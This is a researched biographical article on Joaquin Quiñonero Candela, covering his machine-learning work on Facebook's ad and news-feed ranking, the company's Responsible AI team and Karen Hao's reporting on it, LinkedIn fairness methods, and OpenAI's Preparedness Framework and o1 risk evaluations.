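# Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, from Facebook's Responsible AI team to OpenAI's Preparedness team

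## Machine learning at Facebook, 2012 to 2018

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela is a machine learning specialist who built the organisation that spread the technique through Facebook's products, then led the company's Responsible AI team. In 2024 he joined OpenAI, where he headed the team that tests new models for catastrophic risks. The journalist Karen Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, argued that his early work at Facebook had helped falsehood and extremism spread and that his Responsible AI team had not addressed the problem. His move to OpenAI therefore raises the question of what he built at Facebook, what harm it did, and how much of it he had the authority to decide.

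What he built relied on machine learning, in which a model gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. To predict clicks on advertisements, engineers collect records of which ads the site showed, who saw them, and whether each person clicked. During training, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those records as closely as possible. The model then estimates the probability of a click, say 2%, for a new pairing of person and ad. Advertisers on such systems pay for clicks, so better predictions increase revenue almost directly.

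### From Bing's ads to Facebook's news feed

In early 2012 Quiñonero Candela managed a team in Microsoft Research's UK office that used machine learning to get more clicks on Bing ads. That March, by Hao's account, he visited a friend at Facebook and watched a lone engineer make a major change to the website, which would have involved a lot of bureaucracy at Microsoft. He signed an offer within a week. Facebook was about to go public and wanted to take advertising revenue from Google, and he was soon managing a team much like his old one.

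He and his colleagues described their method in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), when the site had over 750 million daily users and a million active advertisers. The model has two stages. First, each tree in a set of decision trees sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions (is this user under 35? has she clicked on this advertiser before?). The end point the case reaches in each tree then becomes an input to a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results into a total *s*, and converts that total into the probability of a click, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The trees identify useful combinations of traits, and the regression determines how much each combination counts. Together they outperformed either method alone by over 3%, which the team considered a significant improvement for the system as a whole.

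The team also built tools to develop models faster. Hao reports that the time needed to build, train and test a new model fell from between six and eight weeks to one. The staff who ran the news feed, the stream of posts each user sees on opening Facebook, wanted the same thing. The techniques carried over naturally, since models trained on likes and shares instead of ad clicks can predict who will like or share a post.

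This success caught the attention of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, who decided to invest heavily in AI. They created a research laboratory, FAIR, and a second organisation, Applied Machine Learning (AML), to put machine learning into products. According to Hao, Quiñonero Candela took charge of AML around March 2014. In *Inside Facebook's Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever*, a *Fortune* article for which he gave an interview, Higginbotham (2016) dates the group's formation to September 2015. Perhaps the later date marks a reorganisation. By April 2016, AML employed about 100 people, twice as many as FAIR.

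He told Higginbotham that Facebook had to make AI "so completely part of our engineering fabric that you take it for granted". The way he organised this work is the decision from these years that is most clearly his own. He said that at Microsoft a new algorithm tended to stay within the team that had invented it, and that he had deliberately organised things differently at Facebook.

### FBLearner Flow

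Facebook carried this out through FBLearner Flow, an internal platform on which any of its engineers could train a model. Work on the platform began in late 2014, according to *Introducing FBLearner Flow*, a company post from May 2016. Engineers had noticed that the largest gains in accuracy often came from quick experiments and tuning, seldom from a fundamentally new algorithm, and that one improvement might take hundreds of attempts. So the platform made experiments easy to run. A specialist wrote a "workflow", a chain of steps such as splitting the data, training a decision tree, measuring its errors and making predictions. The software identified which steps could run at the same time and assigned them to machines. Other engineers could rerun the workflow on their own data by filling in a form. AML maintained ready-made workflows for common methods, including boosted decision trees and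 logistic regression.

Fewer than 150 people wrote workflows, but by mid-2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers used the platform. They had trained over a million models on it, and the company's prediction service was making more than 6 million predictions a second. Hao gives the same counts of engineers and models, and adds that people with little AI experience could now put a model into use within days. The models recognised images, targeted ads and caught posts that broke the site's rules, among other things. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted in the *Fortune* article that one platform could serve so many purposes, since most models do not carry over from one application to another. The number of engineers using the platform suggests that it could do so within Facebook.

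### How the feed ranked posts

A feed that ranks by engagement works in a loop. When a user opens the site, the software gathers the posts it could show. For each post, models estimate the probability that the user will like it, comment on it or share it. A formula weights those probabilities and adds them into one score, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts first. Whatever the user then does becomes training data. Higginbotham reported that in 2016 Facebook was updating its models every 15 minutes to two hours.

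In a made-up example, a like counts 1 point, a comment 5 and a share 10, and a user might see either of two posts about the same school budget.

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sober summary of the budget | 8% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.18 |
| An angry post accusing officials of theft | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.45 |

The angry post ranks first even though the user is less likely to like it. A comment objecting to it counts as much as one agreeing with it, and the score doesn't depend on whether the accusation is true. In November 2018, Zuckerberg published a simplified chart of this pattern, in which posts received more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules. He proposed training more models to detect these borderline posts and move them down the feed.

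Krishna Gade, who managed news feed engineering from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that new models also had to pass a test. A team tried its model on a small share of users and measured the change in likes, comments, shares and similar counts. If engagement fell too much, the team discarded the model. Otherwise the model went live, and engineers received alerts when the counts dropped. Models meant to catch rule-breaking posts had to pass the same test. In the invented example, a model that correctly demoted the angry post would reduce comments and shares, and so do worse on the test.

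Facebook was trying to increase engagement before AML existed. Teams had experimented with the content and frequency of notifications to raise, among other things, L6/7, the fraction of people who logged in on at least six of the previous seven days. Quiñonero Candela's platform made these efforts much faster and more personalized. Hao describes the testing system as the company's and does not say that he chose the measure or set the cut-off.

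### What Facebook's own researchers found

By 2016 the company was studying the consequences. In an internal presentation that year, which *The Wall Street Journal* later obtained, the Facebook researcher Monica Lee reported that 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from the site's own recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Some of these users would presumably have found such groups anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many people Facebook turned into extremists. But because these joins came from the company's own suggestions, they are hard to attribute to users' choices alone.

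In 2017 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, formed a task force to find out whether maximising engagement was adding to political polarisation. Hao writes that it found a correlation and concluded that reducing polarisation would mean accepting less engagement. A mid-2018 document proposed several remedies, such as recommending a wider range of groups, and described some of them as "antigrowth". Most were not adopted, and the task force disbanded. Facebook disputed the *Journal*'s reporting of these events. The published account of the task force does not mention Quiñonero Candela, and the company's leadership made the decision to drop the proposals.

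A former AI researcher who joined in 2018 went further and told Hao that "study after study" by his team had shown that engagement-maximising models made users more polarised. Those studies are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they were experiments. An experiment would be needed to tell whether the feed changed people or whether people who were already hardening in their views chose harsher material.

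### What later experiments found

The largest took place on Facebook itself during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess of Princeton and 16 other academics worked with researchers from Meta, Facebook's parent company. The experiment covered about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). For three months, a randomly chosen group saw posts in reverse chronological order, while the rest kept the usual algorithm. People on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil and hateful content, but more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Their attitudes did not measurably change, including their dislike of the other party's supporters, known as affective polarisation. A companion experiment that removed reshared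 posts found no change in polarisation either.

Meta could not censor the findings, but it controlled the feed, which led to a dispute. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, some of them during the experiment. The comparison group therefore saw a version of the algorithmic feed with unusually little untrustworthy content. Guess's team had found 40.9% less of this content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using separate Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% over the emergency period, so a good part of the algorithm's apparent advantage may have been temporary. They acknowledged that the two studies measured untrustworthiness differently and over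 different dates. Their objection is strong on misinformation but weaker on polarisation, where it gives a reason to doubt the null result but doesn't show that the ordinary feed would have produced a different one.

The second reason for doubt, which matters more for the years before 2018, is that everyone in the 2020 study had already been using an algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study. But when people who had been using the chronological feed were switched to the algorithmic one, their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The algorithm had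 led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If Facebook's feed worked in a similar way, an experiment that removed the algorithm in 2020 would have come too late to detect the effect. Affective polarisation on X did not change in either direction, however, so this argument can support only part of the case against engagement ranking.

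*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selects with those in a chronological feed. The tweets in the engagement-based feed made users feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. Users also valued the political tweets in that feed less than those in the chronological one, which counts against the defence that engagement-based feeds merely give people what they want.

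*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that changed the ranking directly. The researchers recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, and flagged posts with at least four. Participants used X normally for three days, then had seven days of treatment. Those whose feeds pushed the flagged posts down rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and those who saw more of the flagged posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The team equates these shifts to roughly three years of the long-run American trend, though the margins of error reach almost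 to zero.

So hostile posts do have some effect on feelings, but whether engagement ranking favours them is less clear than the school budget example suggests. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Their interventions did not significantly change time spent, reposts or likes.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the longest of the newer experiments and the only one to include Facebook, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some raised constructive posts, and others added news or material that challenged party stereotypes. Pooled, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook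 fell by 0.37 minutes a day. The trade-off runs in the direction Cox's task force described, but the loss of time looks small next to the substantial loss under the chronological feed in 2020. Users did report slightly worse experiences.

None of these studies measured Facebook as it was between 2012 and 2018, and nobody can now rerun that feed. The later results make it plausible that ranking by engagement made individual American users' feelings slightly more hostile, but they give little support to the idea that the feed was the main cause of the country's polarisation. They also leave out the settings where the damage may have been greatest. Reordering one person's posts does not show what happens when publishers and politicians learn what the ranking rewards and write accordingly, an effect that Stray and colleagues say their design could not capture. The experiments did not test the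 group recommendations behind the 64% figure. They all studied users in the United States, whereas the most serious charge against Facebook in these years concerns Myanmar, where false stories and hate speech about the Rohingya minority spread on the site before and during a genocide. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence there.

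## Facebook's Responsible AI team and Karen Hao's investigation, 2018 to 2021

Quiñonero Candela had left AML by the time Facebook made that admission about Myanmar. In March 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from their Facebook accounts to try to influence their votes. Days later he was due to speak at a conference about AI, ethics and privacy. Hao reports that he considered cancelling, but he went and told the audience he had just had his hardest five days at the company. Schroepfer then asked him to start a team to examine how Facebook's algorithms affected society. The team, called the Society and AI Lab (SAIL), began in April 2018 with five people from different parts of the company, and he was largely free to choose what it worked on.

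He told Hao that the scandal had made him ask what staying would mean for his integrity. "There's no boundary between Facebook and me," he said. He was born in Spain and raised in Morocco, where he had seen free speech suppressed. He had joined Facebook around the time of the Arab Spring, when experts were praising social media for helping protesters organise. He stayed because he believed he could do more good by helping to turn the company around than by leaving. He read the research on algorithmic fairness and consulted civil rights experts and moral philosophers.

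One early proposal at SAIL was to use sentiment analysis, software that infers opinions from text, to find comments expressing extreme views. Facebook would hide them by default, and users could click to reveal them. Hao heard about the proposal from an anonymous former leader in Facebook's AI organisation who attended some of the early meetings. She does not say who dropped it, or whether Quiñonero Candela took it to his superiors. SAIL also planned to write guidelines for product teams, and some hoped it would eventually review the company's AI projects and stop those that broke the rules. But former employees told Hao that work which did not help growth struggled to get money and support, and many of SAIL's ideas stayed academic.

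### The meeting with Zuckerberg

In late August 2018 Trump promoted the hashtag #StopTheBias, part of a Republican campaign accusing Facebook, Twitter and Google of suppressing conservatives. On 20 September, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since SAIL's creation. By Hao's account, he wanted to know everything Quiñonero Candela had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from content-moderation models. AI bias became the team's top priority, and the team got more money and staff. Rachad Alao, who joined as engineering director in April 2019, told Hao that the leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work.

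Hao thinks the Republican complaints prompted the meeting. In a podcast interview, Earwolf's *Why Facebook Refuses to Fix the Misinformation Crisis It Created* (2021), she said that Facebook had never confirmed that anti-conservative bias came up, and that she was relying on the timing. The timing is suggestive, but the company had other reasons to worry about bias. It was running thousands of models and had measured almost none of them for bias. A few months later the US housing department accused Facebook of inferring users' race and using it to choose their housing ads, which is illegal. Schroepfer also expected Congress to legislate against algorithmic discrimination. Facebook denied that it did the bias work to protect growth or because it anticipated regulation. A spokesperson said it had built the team because "it was the right thing to do".

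SAIL was also working on bias before Zuckerberg took an interest. Isabel Kloumann, a founding member, had brought an early tool for measuring it. According to Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias*, she presented the tool at Facebook's developer conference on 2 May 2018 and described using it to check the quality of job recommendations for men and women and for people over and under 40. So Zuckerberg expanded one of the team's existing projects at the expense of the others. He set the priority, and nothing in Hao's account suggests that Quiñonero Candela resisted it.

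In 2020 SAIL merged with a data privacy team to form the Responsible AI team. By 2021 Quiñonero Candela and Alao apparently led it together. Hao calls Quiñonero Candela the team's leader, but his title was technical lead, and in Facebook's *Teaching fairness to machines* Schroepfer said Alao led the company's Responsible AI efforts.

### Fairness Flow

Kloumann's tool became Fairness Flow. An engineer supplies a model's predictions, the correct answers and the group each person belongs to. The software calculates the model's performance for each group, which might reveal that a face detector misses more dark-skinned faces or that a spam filter overestimates the risk from one group's posts. It can also check the people who label training examples, by comparing their labels with those of experts. Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works* (2021) describes it as a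 diagnostic tool that cannot resolve a fairness problem on its own.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as fair, and the definitions conflict. Quiñonero Candela described three in *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, a Weights & Biases interview that seems to date from 2020. Minimum quality of service means that a model must work well enough for everyone, even if it works better for some. Equality means treating everyone the same, and equity means giving extra weight to groups with a history of disadvantage.

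Quiñonero Candela's example was an Indian election with almost a billion eligible voters, in which Facebook could not hire enough people to review even a decent fraction of posts. A model estimated how likely each post was to concern politics or civic life, and reviewers started with the likeliest. If the model scored posts too high in one language and too low in another, reviewers would spend too much time on the first. His team chose equality, checking that a score of 0.6 meant roughly a 60% chance in every major language and region. Language and region stood in for caste and religion because Facebook did not hold data on those. A supporter of equity might have sent more reviewers to the communities that had suffered most from manipulation. He said engineers should raise such questions but leave the answers to policy experts, local staff and outsiders.

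Hao called the team's work "essentially irrelevant" to the problem of misinformation. The Indian example suggests this is a little too harsh, because the work affected which voters got protection from false claims, though it did not change how the feed ranked those claims.

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), which Quiñonero Candela co-wrote, sets out the team's method. It starts from the harm that mistakes do. Suppose that missing a post that breaks the rules is *c* times as bad as removing one that doesn't, and that a particular post has probability *p* of breaking them. Leaving it up has an expected harm of *p* × *c*, and removing it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so removal is better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. The threshold doesn't depend on how often a group breaks the rules, so it should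 be the same for every group as long as mistakes are equally bad whichever group they affect. A group that breaks the rules more often will then have more posts removed.

Many researchers instead define fairness as equal error rates. Bakalar and colleagues argue against this with the example of a hypothetical cancer. Doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 20%, which misses 22% of cancers in women and 43% in men, because more of the men's cases are in the low-risk categories. To close the gap, doctors would have to treat more low-risk men or fewer high-risk women. Either change makes one group worse off without helping the other. Requiring equal error rates on a social network would also reward cheating. Members of a group could flood the site with harassment that the software easily catches, which would lower the share of their bad posts that it misses. To restore equality, the system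 would then have to be more lenient with the rest of their posts.

### Two rules for catching misinformation

The Fairness Flow documentation applied this reasoning to politics. If conservatives or liberals post a greater fraction of misinformation, as judged by public consensus, a fair model should flag a greater fraction of that group's posts. According to Hao, members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a vice president and Facebook's highest-ranking Republican, instead applied the rule that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals.

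For example, suppose two groups each publish 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are false in group A and 500 in group B. A detector finds 80% of the false posts in each group and flags no true ones.

| Rule | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | False posts missed | Accurate posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag in proportion to violations | 800 | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Equal impact, by flagging less in A | 400 | 400 | 700 | 0 |
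| Equal impact, by flagging more in B | 800 | 800 | 200 at best | 300 at least |

Equal impact either more than doubles the number of false posts left unflagged or makes the detector flag accurate ones, since group B does not have 800 false posts to find. The problem gets worse as the gap between the groups' numbers of false posts widens. If group B had posted only 10 false posts, a detector that flagged only false posts could flag no more than 10 of group A's 1,000.

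A former Facebook researcher told Hao that something like this had happened when Kaplan's team blocked a model for detecting medical misinformation. The model had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, but Kaplan's team would not release it until the researchers removed the disparity. The researcher said a model altered in that way "would have literally no impact on the actual problem". Hao added on the podcast that the team building these models had serious trouble keeping staff because its work kept going to waste.

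This anonymous researcher, whose own work the policy team reviewed, is the only source for the anti-vaccine case. *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* had reported similar interventions by Facebook's policy staff. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team told Hao that these were individual instances that others had mischaracterised, and declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models.

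*MIT Technology Review* later corrected a line that suggested Kaplan had used Fairness Flow. He had not, but the magazine maintained that members of his team had used the notion of fairness to request retraining that directly contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines. It also clarified when Alao had joined the company. The incidents Hao reported show that the policy staff could stop a model, a power the Responsible AI team did not have. Hao acknowledges that many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so they are not evidence that the tool failed.

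The Responsible AI team could not require anyone to use its tool, Fairness Flow. Hao reported that no product team had to test its models for fairness, and that pay incentives still depended on engagement and growth. Facebook confirmed on 31 March 2021 that the tool was "currently optional", and said it aimed to require comprehensive assessments over time. The previous summer, a civil rights audit that Facebook had commissioned had called for regular, mandatory testing.

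Outside researchers doubted that compulsory use would achieve much. In VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*, Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London objected that the method seemed to accept prejudice as long as it was systemic. The method does have this limit, because it compares predictions with recorded behaviour. If mostly men click on ads for technology jobs, a model that shows the ads mostly to men could pass. Bakalar and colleagues would presumably answer that this problem concerns the product's goals, which they separate from a model's accuracy. They write that unfairness at this level may require rethinking a product's purpose, and that product leaders would have to commit the resources. By the same logic, whether the news feed should maximise engagement was a question for Facebook's leadership.

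### Hao's argument

In spring 2020 Ari Entin, who handled communications for Facebook's AI work, offered Hao a closer look at that work, and she chose to focus on Quiñonero Candela. Over nine months she interviewed him regularly by video, usually with Entin on the call. She had not set out to write about fairness, but the two men steered her back to AI bias when she asked about misinformation and hate speech. She concluded that the Responsible AI team had never made misinformation its main focus, that no other team had a mandate to change the ranking models to limit it, and that the company's pursuit of growth explained both.

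The claim about the team's focus has the firmest support, because it rests on the team's own documentation and on named sources, including Quiñonero Candela. A month after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Hao asked him why his team had not looked at changing the ranking models to reduce misinformation and extremism. He said that was the job of other teams and that it was "not feasible" for his own to study everything, though he conceded that the subject would come up in future discussions. That limit does not explain why the team studied bias rather than ranking, and Hao points to Zuckerberg as the reason.

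Rumman Chowdhury, who advised companies on responsible AI, read the team's documentation and thought its work was oddly disconnected from the problems Facebook was known for. Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit that studies technology companies, asked whether recommending extremist groups to everyone would count as fair.

It is harder to verify that no other team had the mandate. Entin and a second spokesperson gave Hao what they described as a full list of Facebook's other work on "integrity", the company's term for problems such as misinformation and hate speech. She found no such mandate on the list, but she does not reproduce it. A spokesperson replied that Facebook spreads this work across the teams with the relevant expertise. Hao contrasted this with an earlier remark by Schroepfer, who had called a dedicated central team "best practice" for an important problem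 that is not yet well defined.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since many teams can work on parts of a problem while nobody is responsible for changing what the feed maximises. Facebook's emergency changes around the 2020 election show that its staff could make the feed show less untrustworthy content when the leadership wanted it. But those changes were temporary, which fits Hao's complaint that nobody had a standing mandate to make such changes.

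Hao's explanation, the pursuit of growth, is an inference. Some of her evidence comes from documents, such as the paper in which the task force labelled some of its own proposals "antigrowth", but much of it comes from anonymous sources. One former researcher said his team had proposed showing fewer depressing posts to users who seemed depressed, and that the leadership hesitated because this would reduce engagement. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of the proposal. On the podcast, Hao described the company's engagement test more mildly than in the article. She said that when a model reduced engagement but did very well against misinformation, staff from several departments would discuss whether to accept the loss, though they usually decided against it.

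This is good evidence that growth often won when the two goals conflicted, but weaker evidence for Hao's claim that everything Facebook did came from "a single motivation". Fear of Republican anger, legal risk and a sincere interest in fairness could each have led the company to work on bias. Hao treats political and legal threats as threats to growth, but a motive that broad can explain almost any decision a company makes. She also acknowledged on the podcast that team members had good intentions of their own, since tools built to answer conservatives could also detect racial and gender bias.

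Near the end of their last interview, Quiñonero Candela said that people often unfairly treated AI as "the culprit", because users would spread lies and hate with or without it. Hao asked whether he believed that algorithms had done nothing to change the problem. "I don't know," he said, and added, "That's my honest answer." This answer was defensible on political polarisation in early 2021, before results from any of the large experiments on feeds were published. It is harder to defend on extremism and borderline content, given Lee's 2016 finding on extremist groups and Zuckerberg's 2018 chart.

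### Replies and reception

*MIT Technology Review* published the article on 11 March 2021. On the same day Facebook (2021) announced *Fairness On The Ground*, which looked like a rebuttal. Hao explained that the company had given her an early draft for her story and had timed the release hoping that the paper and her article would complement each other.

Schroepfer gave Facebook's official response. He called the article's core narrative incorrect but, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Facebook, Google, and the tension between profits and fairness*, did not dispute its facts. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, called the piece "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent" in tweets collected in The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021). Hao and her editor reviewed his claims and found no errors in the article.

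LeCun also argued that polarisation had fallen in many countries where people use Facebook just as much, and blamed American cable news and talk radio. That is a reasonable objection to holding Facebook responsible for American divisions, but it does not address the criticism of what the Responsible AI team worked on. He conceded that Facebook had not acted quickly enough in Myanmar "to prevent some bad things from happening". Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, also compared Facebook with tabloids and talk radio, but agreed that it had been irresponsible.

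Others were more impressed, including the technology blogger John Gruber, who called the article "staggeringly well-reported" and quoted its central passage at length (Gruber, 2021). At a House hearing on disinformation on 25 March, Representative Debbie Dingell cited the article and asked Zuckerberg whether the pattern in his 2018 chart still held (MIT Technology Review, *Mark Zuckerberg still won't address the root cause of Facebook's misinformation problem*, 2021). The hearing record includes the article's full text.

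Some readers saw Quiñonero Candela mainly as a victim of his employer. *Social engagement vs social good*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that management had "obstructed" him from reducing the harm done by his own algorithms. This goes beyond what Hao reported. She wrote that his superiors chose his priorities, but she did not describe them refusing a request from him to change the ranking models.

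### His departure and the end of the team

Quiñonero Candela announced in June 2021 that he was leaving Facebook, and left that September with no new job. He wrote that he wanted to put his family first "not in theory, but in practice", and to take over the work at home so that his wife could study and work. He also wanted to consider work outside AI. According to Paul's *A Top Facebook AI Researcher Departs After Almost a Decade*, he described Responsible AI as "never fully defined and never done" and said he fully trusted the people who led the team. He does not mention Hao's article in the passages Paul quotes. That October he gave a public talk about the ethical trade-offs he had faced at Microsoft and Facebook, which MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Perspectives* (2021) advertised as "a perspective from the trenches".

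The company, by then called Meta, continued the fairness work without him. Bakalar and colleagues had written that they sometimes lacked the data to compare groups. Meta later used a privacy-protecting version of a statistical method that estimates race from surnames and addresses to measure, in aggregate, whether ads reached different groups fairly.

In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, a separate group of about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists, according to Fortune's *Meta axes responsible innovation team* (2022). The Responsible AI team lasted until November 2023, more than two years after Quiñonero Candela left. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the break-up in Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). Most of the team's members moved to the division building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure.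 Jon Carvill, another company representative, said in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* that they would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta.

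## LinkedIn and the OpenAI Preparedness role, 2022 to 2025

After leaving Facebook, Quiñonero Candela was a technical fellow at LinkedIn from February 2022 to March 2024, according to Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a copy of his LinkedIn profile. He worked on AI fairness, among other things, and was the first author of the company's account of its method.

Quiñonero Candela had already distinguished equality from equity at Facebook. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applies equality to the model ("equal AI treatment") and equity to the product as a whole, which has to work well for groups that face extra barriers ("product equity"). Suppose a recruiter's search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20% of the qualified people, the list satisfies equal treatment. LinkedIn could still act on the imbalance,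 but through the product, for example by telling recruiters that their search contains few women and suggesting broader criteria.

For models that allocate scarce opportunities, such as places in those search results, the test of equal treatment is predictive parity, written Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, where Y is the real outcome, A is the person's group and Ŷ is the model's score. Among people with the same score, group should make no difference to the outcome. If 30% of the men with a certain score turn out to be qualified, 30% of the women with that score should be too. If the figure for women were 40%, the model would be underrating them. When the opportunities aren't scarce, as when a member browses job recommendations, the model only has to provide the minimum quality of service.

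Facebook's Fairness Flow also compared groups, but it concentrated on the threshold at which a model acts on a post. LinkedIn mostly ranks people, so parity has to hold at every score. Quiñonero Candela's team had already checked the scores of its Indian election model in much the same way. The larger addition was a procedure for dealing with any gap a test finds. Engineers look for the cause, then try remedies that need no demographic data, such as better training examples. If those fail, they may adjust the scores by group, but only if experiments show that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

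Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues conceded that equal treatment could preserve existing inequalities and called this a "conscious choice". The method also depends on knowing which group people belong to. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), a LinkedIn paper, reported that about 6% of US members had volunteered their race or ethnicity, too few for general testing. On LinkedIn's news feed, the test checks whether the ranking is fair to the people who post. It does not address which kinds of post the feed should promote, the question Hao had pressed Quiñonero-Candela on at Facebook.

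### How he came to lead the Preparedness team

In an interview for OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), Quiñonero Candela said he first joined a "tiny team" in the company's safety systems group that worked on how people interact with AI. OpenAI later asked him to help with Preparedness, the team it had set up in 2023 to measure whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. He said he loved the team's quantitative approach, which replaced "vibe-based" discussion of such dangers with tests.

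The team's first head was Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor. In July 2024 OpenAI removed him from the post and assigned him to work on AI reasoning, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Less than a week later a group of Democratic senators wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive, about the company's safety practices. Altman announced that "Joaquin and Lilian" were taking over the team "as part of unifying our safety work", according to Kaur and Biswas (2024), in *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*. Lilian Weng was already a senior safety leader at OpenAI. The researcher Tejal Patwardhan was to manage much of the team's work.

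His profile lists him as Head of Preparedness from March 2024, four months before Altman's announcement. His LinkedIn job ended in March too, so the profile probably includes his first OpenAI job under the later title. His own account in the interview supports the July date. If he started in July, he led the team for about eight months, sharing the post with Weng until she left the company in November.

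### The rules he inherited

OpenAI published the rules for the team's work, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), seven months before Quiñonero Candela took over. "We really need to have science," Mądry said at the time in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). The framework covers risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Its four categories are cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, acquire resources and improve itself without human help.

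A model scores Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. For CBRN threats, a Low model is about as useful as a textbook or search engine. A Medium model gives experts meaningful help in creating a known threat. A High model does the same for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, or lets an expert develop a new kind of threat. A Critical model might let an expert create something as dangerous as a new pathogen of the most serious class.

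The team first tests each model without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular misuse, to find the worst it could do. It then repeats the tests with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI may release a model only if it scores Medium or below in every category after safeguards, and may continue developing it only if it scores High or below.

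In one of OpenAI's worked examples, the Preparedness team finds that a new model scores High on persuasion, meaning it could influence a country as much as a leading national figure might. The team reports this to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which accepts the evidence and agrees on safeguards to bring the score down to Medium. The company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board may reverse.

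In December 2023, the blogger thezvi welcomed the rules in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and said they exceeded his expectations. But he found them vague in places, thought the Critical thresholds were too high, and warned that the system relied on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the measurements. The team's method of turning test results into scores therefore mattered as much as the release rule.

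### Scoring o1

The fullest example from Quiñonero Candela's time is o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI (2024) published o1's system card, the safety report released with a model, on 5 December.

To test cybersecurity skills, the team used over a hundred "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 46% of the high-school ones, 13% of the college-level ones and 13% of the professional ones, and it scored Low for cybersecurity risk.

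The biology results were more worrying. When 46 experts compared answers, they rated those from o1 without safeguards above those written by other experts 75% of the time for accuracy and 80% for ease of carrying out the procedure. Six biologists used the model for a week, and all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. But o1 did worse than the median PhD scientist at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Outside specialists also tried 34 scenarios for designing new chemical or biological threats and rated 22 Medium and 12 Low. o1 scored Medium for CBRN risk because it could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat.

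OpenAI ruled out a High rating because, it said, creating such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. That is plausible, but the card describes no experiment in which novices used the model. OpenAI based its judgement about novices on question sets, simulated tasks and tests with experts.

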